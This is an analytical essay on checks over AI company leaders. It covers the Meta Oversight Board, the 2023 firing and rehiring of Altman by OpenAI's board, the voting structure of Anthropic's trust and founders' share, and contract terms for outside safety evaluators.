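Meta's Oversight Board has a narrow veto and a broad right to advise. Its advice has probably affected more users, since a binding ruling may change only one post. In response to the Board's recommendations, Meta started labelling AI-generated content, according to the Board. It also gave users more specific notices when it removed posts after a government complaint, Turner reports. But these improvements probably mattered less to Zuckerberg than the changes he made in January 2025 without asking the Board.

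An objection to narrow vetoes is that they move wrongdoing to decisions they don't cover. If a committee can block public releases, a leader can keep a dangerous model inside the company and use it to plan his strategy or build its successor. If a board can restore deleted posts, he can leave the posts up and change the software that decides who sees them.

There is little evidence that either leader has evaded a veto in this way on purpose. According to CNA, many observers saw Zuckerberg's changes as an attempt to please conservatives and the incoming Trump administration. The Board had no power over those changes, so he didn't need to evade it. But harm can fall outside the list without anyone intending it, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. The objection is weaker when the veto covers something the leader can't avoid for long. A company that earns its money by selling AI has to release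 models eventually, while Meta has many ways to hide a post.

An outside body would do better with a firm veto over a short list of decisions that are hard to reverse, and a right to see and comment on the rest, than with a veto over every decision. A body that has to approve hundreds of decisions will probably approve most of them without much thought. The body could also be allowed to suspend an unlisted decision for, say, 14 days while it asks the directors to add it to the list.

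Suppose the leader lets only a small group of his own staff use an unreleased model, and the committee finds out. If its veto covers only releases, it can do no more than object in writing. If it can also suspend decisions that aren't on its veto list, it can stop the group from using the model for two weeks and require the directors to vote on whether to allow it. Directors he chose may well side with him, but they will have to do so on the record, after seeing the committee's objection.

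## Giving an outside body the power to dismiss the leader

A body needs the power to dismiss the leader, as well as a veto, when it can no longer believe what he tells it. OpenAI's board had that power in 2023, when Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me; I think that's important," according to Analytics India Magazine. The board fired him that November, but within five days he had his job back and two of the directors who fired him were leaving the board.

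On paper, the check was strong. The directors didn't answer to shareholders (Fortune, 2023), and OpenAI's charter gave them a primary duty "to humanity". The independent directors owned no shares in the company, so they had no money to lose by dismissing the leader.

### From the memos to the reinstatement

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

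Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In October 2025 he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that he had been waiting for a board on which most members were "not obviously friendly with Sam". After several directors left, the board met that condition. Sutskever then took his concerns to the independent directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots.

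Sutskever sent the board a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever feared a leak, so he sent the memo in an email that disappears after reading. He kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

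McCauley testified that the independent directors had their own "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and warnings from senior staff, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner, another independent director, described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause.

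On 17 November, all four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI's announcement (2023) said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. It named Murati interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". Satya Nadella, who heads Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, reportedly learned of the decision a minute before the public did.

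The directors took Brockman off the board and expected him to keep his job, but he quit. He said that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). McCauley testified that directors heard reports that the two men were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

Altman later said, in an account in Quartz, that the directors asked him to come back almost immediately. They then named Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, to replace him. Altman called this "real deception".

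Microsoft, meanwhile, had finished the legal work within 24 hours for a new subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. It then offered every OpenAI employee a job. Hundreds said they would leave. Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's return because, he later testified, he feared the company would be destroyed.

The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley left, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined. At Davos in January 2024, an interviewer reminded Altman of his remark that the board could fire him, and he replied, "The board did that," according to Fortune (2024). By March, D'Angelo was the only director left of the four who had fired Altman.

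### What the WilmerHale review found

In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

According to the summary, the old directors dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They had acted within their "broad discretion", but his conduct "did not mandate removal". Although their announcement had described a "deliberative review process", they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to answer.

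These findings don't settle whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman, because a board may have one even when a leader's conduct doesn't require his dismissal. The summary also confirms that the announcement accurately gave the directors' reasons, one of which was his lack of candour. It doesn't cover whether he had misled them or what had destroyed their trust.

Taylor and Summers had joined the board as Altman returned, which gave them some reason to prefer a finding that let him stay. Sutskever said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence. But without the full report, outsiders can't check the committee's account of what the lawyers found. The board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to his seat. It also added three other directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

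### What came out later

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that they interviewed more than 100 people. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of memos by Sutskever, Amodei and other staff as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei's part calls for some caution because he now runs a rival company. In his blog post a few days later, Altman expressed regret for how he had handled the dispute with the old board, which was not an admission that he lied.

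Musk's lawsuit came to trial the same month. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders, and he asked the court to remove both men from the board. Murati testified by video that Altman was sometimes deceptive and would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

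Altman rejected these accounts on the witness stand. He said he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

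| Disputed question | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did Altman lie to directors and executives? | Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all accused him of dishonesty | Altman denies trying to deceive the board, and no court has decided |
| Did he avoid a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo? | Musk's lawyer alleged that he did and that he falsely said no review was necessary | Sutskever, whose memo raised the matter, does not know whether the review took place |
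| Did the directors act over safety? | The WilmerHale summary rules out concern about product safety, but Sutskever's memo warned of an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely | A director may regard a leader's honesty as part of safety |
| Did Microsoft force Altman's return? | It offered jobs to all the staff, and Musk's lawyer called Nadella "instrumental" | Nadella denies demanding it and says he wanted stability |

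Four witnesses accused Altman of dishonesty, but their accounts were not fully independent. Sutskever took most of his material from Murati, and the other directors relied partly on Sutskever. Toner and McCauley also had their own experience of Altman as directors. By Toner's account, for example, they learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. The testimony makes their distrust understandable, but it doesn't show that every episode in Sutskever's memo happened as he described it.

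### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors had weak evidence for such a drastic step. The memo claimed, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour when he ran it. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo named other people who could have confirmed or denied its claims. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to them, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

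An investigator who reported only to the independent directors could have interviewed those people and copied the relevant records. If two or three witnesses had been willing to repeat their accounts to senior staff on the day of the dismissal, the directors would have been able to explain the decision to anyone who asked. Murati was prepared to describe Altman's conduct under oath in 2026. Before voting to dismiss a leader, a board should find out whether its witnesses will repeat their accounts afterward.

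The board's poor preparation made its weak evidence even less convincing. Sutskever thought the process "was rushed because the board was inexperienced". According to Courthouse News, Nadella said he could get no clear answers from the directors, called the affair "amateur city" and suspected "jealousies". The journalist Keach Hagey attributes the failure largely to the directors' inability to persuade executives and employees, according to the summary of a book excerpt in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

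The directors had a reason to move fast and in secret, since a leader who learns of an inquiry can use his office to stop it. A power to suspend him would have reduced that risk. The charter could let the independent directors suspend the leader on full pay for 14 days, cut off his authority over staff and systems, and give him the allegations in writing. He would still get a hearing, but he would not run the company while he prepared for it. A suspension could provoke the same revolt as a dismissal, so the directors would still have to explain their decision on the first day.

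It is harder to tell how much the employees' shares influenced them. They may have feared losing money, but they may also have trusted Altman or objected to losing him without an explanation. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about his own shares that weekend, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what they had been worth. At the trial he put his stake at about $7 billion. Fear for the company would lead to the same decision as fear for his shares, so even he may be unable to tell how much each influenced him.

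Designers can weaken this incentive without resolving the question. The company could commit in advance to hold any planned sale of employee shares on schedule, whoever is in charge, and set aside bonuses for staff who stay for a year after the leader is dismissed. Neither measure would help much if customers left and the shares became worthless.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable. Hundreds of people who resign together usually can't continue the same work elsewhere the following week, but Microsoft had the money, the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The offer was sensible for Nadella because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or starting a rival.

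OpenAI's best chance to prevent this came when it negotiated Microsoft's investments in 2019, 2021 and 2023. It could have asked Microsoft to promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff as a group for six months after a change of chief executive. Microsoft might have refused, and the promise would have needed careful legal work because competition law restricts agreements not to hire. A more modest arrangement would give the investor several hours' confidential warning, the reasons for the dismissal and an assurance that existing contracts would continue.

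The directors also had no settled successor. Murati was an awkward choice because she had supplied most of the evidence, so critics could say she had gained the job by accusing its holder. Within days the directors replaced her with Shear. That same weekend, they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. If the board had had a successor who had agreed to serve, knew the staff and was not a witness, it would not have had to search for new management during a crisis.

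We can't tell from one case which of these problems was decisive. Microsoft's offer was probably the hardest to overcome once the staff had turned against the board. But if the board had given employees a convincing explanation, they might never have threatened to leave, so better evidence and a clearer statement would have been the easiest improvements.

### Mistaken and factional dismissals

Altman may be right that the directors misunderstood him, and even directors who understand a leader correctly may act partly out of rivalry. The same means that help an honest board remove a bad leader would also help a faction that wanted to remove a good one.

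Some of the facts make the dismissal look factional. In his memo, Sutskever complained that Altman had undermined him personally and set a colleague against him. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever at one point supported removing her from the board, but a few weeks later they both voted to dismiss Altman. He also recalled that she was the director most in favour of a proposed merger with Anthropic.

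Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. Someone who sincerely believes a leader is dangerous still has to wait until he has the votes to remove the leader. The merger talks began after the dismissal, and Sutskever did not know which side had proposed them. But a leader's supporters will use facts like these to discredit a dismissal, whether or not the directors had good motives.

A sensible precaution is to bar both the accuser and the accused from voting. On OpenAI's board, that would have limited Sutskever to being a witness and excluded Altman and Brockman, leaving D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner to decide. The rule must also lower the number of votes needed. If dismissal still required a majority of all six directors, those three votes would not have been enough, and a leader could protect himself by drawing directors into personal disputes that disqualified them from voting.

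Boards also need to decide how sure they must be. Let *p* be the probability that the allegations are true, *C* the harm from dismissing a leader who is innocent, and *K* the harm from keeping one who is guilty. Dismissal then has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, and keeping him has an expected harm of *pK*. Dismissal is the less harmful choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *K*).

If keeping a guilty leader is three times as harmful as dismissing an innocent one, the directors should act once they are more than 25% sure of guilt. If dismissing an innocent leader is three times as harmful as keeping a guilty one, because it might destroy the company, they need to be more than 75% sure. WilmerHale found that OpenAI's directors had not expected to destabilise the company, so they probably underestimated the harm a dismissal could do. Having an interim leader and a plan for the staff reduces that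 harm, so a board that has arranged these in advance can justify acting on less proof.

The formula leaves out the need to persuade other people. Few employees would accept losing their chief executive because the directors were 30% sure he had lied, even if the formula justified dismissing him. Such a low threshold is better suited to a suspension, which the board can reverse.

### Preparing to use the power

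David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board, and that the board may properly dismiss one who does not advance the mission. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinion on facts they asked him to assume. But this duty is of little use if directors haven't prepared to carry it out. The following preparations address what went wrong at OpenAI.

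1. The independent directors retain a law firm that does no work for the company or the leader. They pay it from a fund that he doesn't control, so that they can consult it without his knowledge.

2. Directors can speak to any employee and see any record without asking the leader. They use this right routinely, perhaps by meeting a few staff every month, so that an interview doesn't reveal that an inquiry has begun.

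3. A written standard sets out what justifies suspension and what justifies dismissal. For suspension, the directors might require one credible witness or document. For dismissal, they might require evidence from at least two independent sources, first-hand where possible, and a chance for the leader to reply. The standard should also list conduct that is unacceptable even if no harm follows. Schizer's example was a chief executive who releases a model without a required safety review and lies about it, when the model turns out to be safe.

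4. The board names an interim leader and reviews the choice every year. That person agrees in advance to serve for a fixed period and can run the payroll, the computer systems and the safety work from the first hour. If he or she becomes a witness against the leader, a named alternate takes over.

5. Counsel drafts a public statement before the vote. It gives two or three specific examples that the board can prove, and explains what happens next. "Not consistently candid" invited everyone to guess. If the law prevents the directors from publishing the details, they can at least let senior staff and the main investors read them in confidence.

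6. The directors decide who will call each important investor, customer and team leader, and when. They can tell employees that same day what will happen to their pay, shares and projects. They also work out how the company would operate if a tenth of the staff left, or half of them.

The directors should also agree on how much damage they would accept to keep the leader out. OpenAI's directors argued about this only after the dismissal. According to Sutskever, the executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, which would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but he did not think these were extreme enough. If the directors will give way as soon as the staff threaten to leave, they should know this before they vote, because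 if the dismissal fails, the directors most critical of the leader may lose their seats and the leader may end up stronger.

A board can make most of these arrangements without accusing anyone. Every company needs an interim leader and a plan for its investors in case the chief executive falls ill. The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors would need them too, and so would the OpenAI Foundation. A leader who says his board should be able to fire him can ask it to start on the list while they are still on good terms.

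## Keeping the leader from undoing the check

A leader seldom needs to abolish a board to avoid being dismissed by it. When critics' terms end and friends of the leader take their seats, the board can lose the votes it needs, even if it has made every other preparation for the dismissal. Few people notice these replacements, whereas Google made headlines when it closed its AI council.

### How a check disappears without being abolished

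Suppose a committee of five can stop a founder's releases, and one member's term ends each year. If the founder chooses the replacements, he will have appointed a majority within three years without dismissing anyone. He may be able to disable the committee sooner by leaving seats empty. If the rules require four members to be present for a vote and two resign, the committee cannot vote until he fills a seat, and he can delay doing so.

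The leader can also weaken the committee without acting against its members. He can cut its funds, narrow the list of decisions it covers, or rewrite the charter so that its veto becomes a right to give advice. If none of this works, he can move his researchers and their model to a new company that never agreed to have a committee.

There is a protection against each of these methods, but each has a cost. The periods in the table are only examples.

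| How the leader undoes the check | Protection | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Appoints friends | Someone else chooses the members, and their terms end in different years | Outsiders may choose people who know too little about the work |
| Leaves seats empty | If a seat is empty for 60 days, a named outside body fills it | A rushed choice may be a bad one |
| Cuts the money | The company pays several years' funding into a separate account in advance | The company can't recover the money if the check does poor work |
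| Changes the charter | A change needs the check's consent and a year's notice | Mistakes in the charter last longer |
| Narrows the remit | The charter describes conduct instead of naming products, and the check decides what it covers | The check can extend its own power |
| Moves the work elsewhere | Anyone who receives the models or computers must accept the same check | Ordinary deals take longer, and buyers may pay less |

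The last of these protections is the hardest to make complete. A company can attach conditions to the sale of a model, but its staff can leave without meeting any. When Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees in 2023, they didn't need the board's permission to accept.

A leader can also create a new power beside the check, such as a share with extra votes, without changing the check's own rules. Anthropic's founders openly gained such a share in 2026, and the company published its reasons. A trust already chose most of the company's directors, so this is a good case for working out whether a check would survive a dispute with the people it checks.

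### The purpose and powers of Anthropic's trust

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have good reason to put investors first. The trust would make some directors answer to its trustees. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of daily business and focus on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing them to market.

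The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which only the trust holds. It lets them elect and remove certain directors and entitles them to advance notice of some major decisions. According to loops's pseudonymous reading of the company's charter, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) goes further and says that the trust can stop company decisions. But a right to notice doesn't let trustees block a transfer, so those who object would have to persuade or replace directors in time to prevent it.

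Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead of named people. Its purpose matches the company's, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 charter referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". The change looks harmless, but a leader who could reword the purpose might also change the standard by which trustees judge him.

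Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. The trustees now elect their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who can object to a candidate but has no veto. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reassess them. This makes it easier to remove a lazy trustee, but also an awkward one, since the others need only vote for someone else.

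The trustees may ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues add that the company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding effort that clearly outweighs the benefit to the trust. These are sensible exceptions, but the company decides first whether they apply. The trustees also can't ask for a test result if they don't know anyone ran the test.

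### An empty seat on the board

The trust began with the right to choose one of Anthropic's five directors, and was to gain a second and then a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The company said it delayed this because a young company often works best with few people involved in its decisions, and because an experimental structure might need correcting.

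The trust also had trouble keeping members. A later note in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay critical of the arrangement, records that Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest. Christiano left for a government job in April 2024, which reduced the trust to three members. It later recruited others, including Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve.

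By 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the company's seven board seats, a majority. But Jay Kreps, who held one of those seats, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, as loops points out. That left the trust's directors with three of the six filled seats. They were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

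The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The empty seat therefore gave Amodei the deciding vote for about five months on most questions that might have split the two groups. Nothing suggests that he caused the delay or that such a vote took place. The delay helped him whether or not anyone intended it to, and the trustees were responsible for filling the seat.

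A deadline for filling vacancies would have reduced this risk. Alternatively, the rules could have let the trust's remaining directors share the missing vote until a replacement arrived. That would have kept the majority intact, but a single bad appointment would have done more harm in the meantime.

### The founders' share

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust's Class T share still elects four directors, and that the co-founders' 50.1% of the vote comes from a single Class F share. Founder LLC, a company the co-founders set up for this purpose, holds that share.

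The two shares carry different voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that Class F votes apply to matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders therefore can't use the Class F share to vote out the trust's directors, and the trustees have no vote on most of what stockholders decide.

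Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The 50.1% does not shrink if the company issues more shares or the founders keep fewer ordinary shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes the aim as insulating the leaders from market forces so that they can serve the common good.

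A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Amodei needs three allies, whereas Musk can decide alone at SpaceX. This does limit Amodei, but a designer shouldn't rely on it too heavily. One of the other six founders is his sister, and all of them hold senior posts in the company he runs. They also left OpenAI with him and have stayed together since.

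The number of founders needed to direct the 50.1% share may fall if some leave. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each "continuing" founder has one vote, so if two left, three of the remaining five could direct the share. If a founder who lost his job kept his vote in Founder LLC, Amodei could still help to direct the share after the directors dismissed him.

According to KSL, once most of the founders have gone, the Class F share ends and the board splits into three groups with three-year terms. Stockholders would then need two annual elections to replace most of the directors they choose, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust would effectively run Anthropic from that point. If he is right, the trust will be strongest only after the founders it could have checked have left.

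### Whether the trust could have Amodei dismissed

Amodei has said that the trust can have him removed, although under the filing it can do so only through the directors it chooses.

Suppose the trustees learn that Amodei lied to them about a safety test. They ask the four directors they elected to dismiss him. If all four agree, they can outvote the other three directors. If one of the four refuses, the trustees can replace that director with someone who takes the lie more seriously, and the board can vote again. This could take weeks, but it wouldn't need the founders' consent.

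According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's trust elects only three directors by itself. It nominates the fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The site compiled its account from another outlet's story and rounds the founders' votes up to 51%, so it is weak evidence on details. Still, Anthropic says in the registration statement only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which allows for an exception.

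Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a company when a single holder can elect most of its board, as the trust can at Anthropic. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put her on the committee. So the trust's control of the board, which exists to limit the founders, also allows a founder to help choose directors.

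If Head Topics has the rule right, the trustees could be sure of three votes out of seven. They could dismiss Amodei only if the fourth director agreed, and they couldn't replace that director without the committee's consent. If they left the seat empty, the vote would tie at three to three and the motion would fail, unless the rules bar Amodei from voting on his own dismissal. Head Topics also reports that the founders are expected to control the committee. But KSL names only Daniela Amodei, and if she were outnumbered, the committee might well consent to a replacement.

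TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that during OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Investors may have found that comforting, but it would be bad news for the strength of the check if the reason was that Anthropic's directors were less able to dismiss a chief executive, rather than better prepared to do so.

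### How many votes it would take to remove the trust

Morley and colleagues describe several ways to change the trust. The trustees can change it by agreement with the stockholders. They could also change it by agreement with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' agreement.

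In their 2023 accounts, the lawyers and Anthropic did not give the size of that supermajority, saying only that it would grow as the trust gained power. Reports have put it at 85%. The calculations below assume that this figure still applies after the listing and, in the first two cases, that Class F votes count towards it, though neither assumption is certain.

Out of every 100 votes, Founder LLC casts 50.1 and everyone else casts 49.9. Without the founders, nobody can come close to 85, so any four of them could save the trust from all the other stockholders combined. To remove it, they would need this share of everyone else's votes:

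(85 − 50.1) / 49.9 = 34.9 / 49.9 ≈ 70%.

That overstates the task, because some of those other votes are the founders' own. According to a breakdown in Financial Express, each of the seven founders also has 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, or 11.2% together. If they all voted the same way, they would start with 61.3% of the vote and need 23.7 of the remaining 38.7 percentage points.

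The founders would still have the power to block without the Class F share. Each holds about 3.2% of the Class A stock, the ordinary voting shares, so any five of them have just over the 15% they would need.

| Votes that count towards the 85% | Founders needed to block removal | Share of the other votes needed to remove the trust |
|---|---|---|
| All votes, treating the founders' ordinary shares as outsiders' | Four | About 70% |
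| All votes, with all seven founders voting their ordinary shares together | Four | About 61% |
| Class A shares only, with all seven founders voting together | Five | About 81% |

How hard it is to win 61% or 70% of the other votes depends on the dispute. If the trust's directors wanted to stop selling the company's best model for a year, many investors might gladly join the founders in removing the trust. If the founders wanted to remove it to hide their misconduct, investors would have less reason to help.

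The founders may have an easier way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, who read the registration statement closely, concludes that they can do it together with the company's employees. Anthropic gives its employees, other than the co-founders, Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain matters. Changing the trust may be one of them, in which case the calculations above may be for the wrong vote. Requiring the employees' consent would protect the trust well from investors but less well from a popular founder, as the 2023 revolt by OpenAI's staff suggests.

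### The case for leaving a way out

The essay calling the trust possibly powerless argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic has not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. This objection is harder to answer because, according to loops, as of early October 2026 the company had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can choose as a director. The charter at the time gave stockholders no way to override the trust, so any rule allowing it was presumably in one of the unpublished agreements.

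The listing addresses part of this criticism. If Class F votes count, outside investors can't gather a supermajority while the founders oppose them, so a large shareholder who wants faster releases can't vote the trust away. But the trust's survival now depends more on the founders, the people it most needs to be able to check.

Anthropic's designers deliberately allowed a supermajority to change the trust without the trustees' agreement. They called the trust an experiment and wrote that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try", so they wanted a way to correct mistakes while still making the trust hard to get around. The required supermajority rises over time because the company would most need to repair the trust early on, when it knew least about how the trust worked. Later, the company would have more experience and its technology would be more dangerous.

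This argument is reasonable because trustees can go wrong too. Five people who elect one another might develop the same blind spot. They might dismiss an honest chief executive because of a rumour, or choose directors who favour a rival. If nobody could overrule them, they would be as unaccountable as an unchecked leader.

But that doesn't mean the founders should have a large say in the correction. A better rule might require a majority of the founders' votes and, counted separately, a large majority of the votes held by investors with no ties to the founders. Either group could then block the other's attempt to remove the trust.

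Even that rule fails when the founders and investors want the same thing, such as a quick release. Delaying any change to the trust by a year would help, because employees, journalists and regulators would have time to object. It would also help if the trust kept its powers during that year, including the power to replace directors, though bad trustees would keep their powers too. An outside panel could have the power to suspend trustees for proven misconduct, but not for decisions it dislikes.

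According to KSL, if the trust's share ends or passes to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But nobody whose main duty is the mission would then choose the directors who interpret those provisions.

### Who enforces the trust and watches the trustees

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect them. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, so although it exists to benefit humanity, it has no beneficiaries who can sue. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement lets the company enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough.

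Neither the company nor its large stockholders are well placed to protect the public from the founders. Suppose the trustees leave a board seat empty for two years because they can't agree on a candidate. The company could sue them, but its chief executive may be content with a weaker majority against him. Large stockholders could also sue, but they may think the company makes more money without another cautious director. Someone outside the company who was harmed by an unsafe model is not among those who can sue the trustees. Public officials can at least enforce the safety promises OpenAI made to two attorneys general.

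The trustees have an agreement with the company, so they can presumably sue if it breaks its promises to them, for example by refusing them a document without a good reason. But they might need to ask the company for the money to hire a lawyer. A legal fund set up in advance would avoid this, provided that the company couldn't freeze it during a dispute.

Trustees also need someone to watch them. It is better to divide this work among people who don't depend on one another than to add another committee, which would itself need watching. A university, a professional body and a retired judge might each name some of the trustees for a single six-year term. None of them could then fill the trust with its own allies, and trustees wouldn't have to please their colleagues every year. A court could remove a trustee for taking a bribe or never attending meetings. Any former trustee, or any group of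 50 employees, could ask the court to order the trust to fill an empty seat.

This would have its own problems. A university might choose famous people with little time, and a few angry employees could use a lawsuit to distract the trustees. A poor trustee who did nothing bad enough for a court to act could stay for six years. A short annual report would make such problems easier to notice. It could record who attended meetings, how long each seat stayed empty, which requests for information the company refused, and whether the trustees met anyone at the company without the chief executive's staff present.

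## Letting outside reviewers see inside the project

Even a body with secure seats and the power to dismiss the leader will probably fail if it gets its facts from him, because he can easily withhold them. Others can see him override a veto or rewrite a charter, but he can hide a failed test from his directors just by leaving a page out of a file.

Asking the project's leader for more reports helps only a little if the leader's own staff write them. Suppose a safety committee demands every test result on a new model. The staff send them all, but describe the one alarming result as a trial run with faulty equipment. To check this, the committee needs someone who can open the original record, read what the testers wrote to each other that day, and ask one of them about it in private.

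In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators who could do some of this. A leader could hide things much more easily under some of their contracts than under others.

### The terms to settle

An agreement to admit reviewers has to settle at least nine things, and a leader can exploit a gap in any of them.

| Term | What a leader can do if the contract is vague |
|---|---|
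| Scope | Confine the review to the model that worries him least |
| Documents | Supply summaries instead of original records |
| Access to staff | Choose who talks to the reviewers |
| Duration | End the review before the reviewers understand what they are reading |
| Payment | Hint that next year's fee depends on this year's report |
| Other business | Reward the reviewers' employer with unrelated work |
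| Right to publish | Keep an unwelcome report private |
| Redaction | Remove the evidence and leave a conclusion that nobody can check |
| Refused access | Say no at no cost to himself |

Evaluators have asked for several of these protections. According to Reuters, more than 200 researchers have signed a public letter of September 2026 calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published that month include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is sensible for a security flaw, but without a fixed limit a leader could delay a report until after the release it warns about.

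Reviewers also need enough time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models know about biology, five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio disclosed this under a voluntary standard, according to which reviewers often need 20 business days.

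A leader will probably be least eager to define what happens when he refuses access. A company has good reasons to withhold some records, such as its lawyers' advice, so the contract can't promise access to everything. But it can require reviewers to log each request and answer, and it can send disputed requests to an outsider who must decide within five days. It can also bar the company from releasing a model while a request about its tests is outstanding, which gives the leader a reason to answer quickly.

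### From the September promises to the contracts

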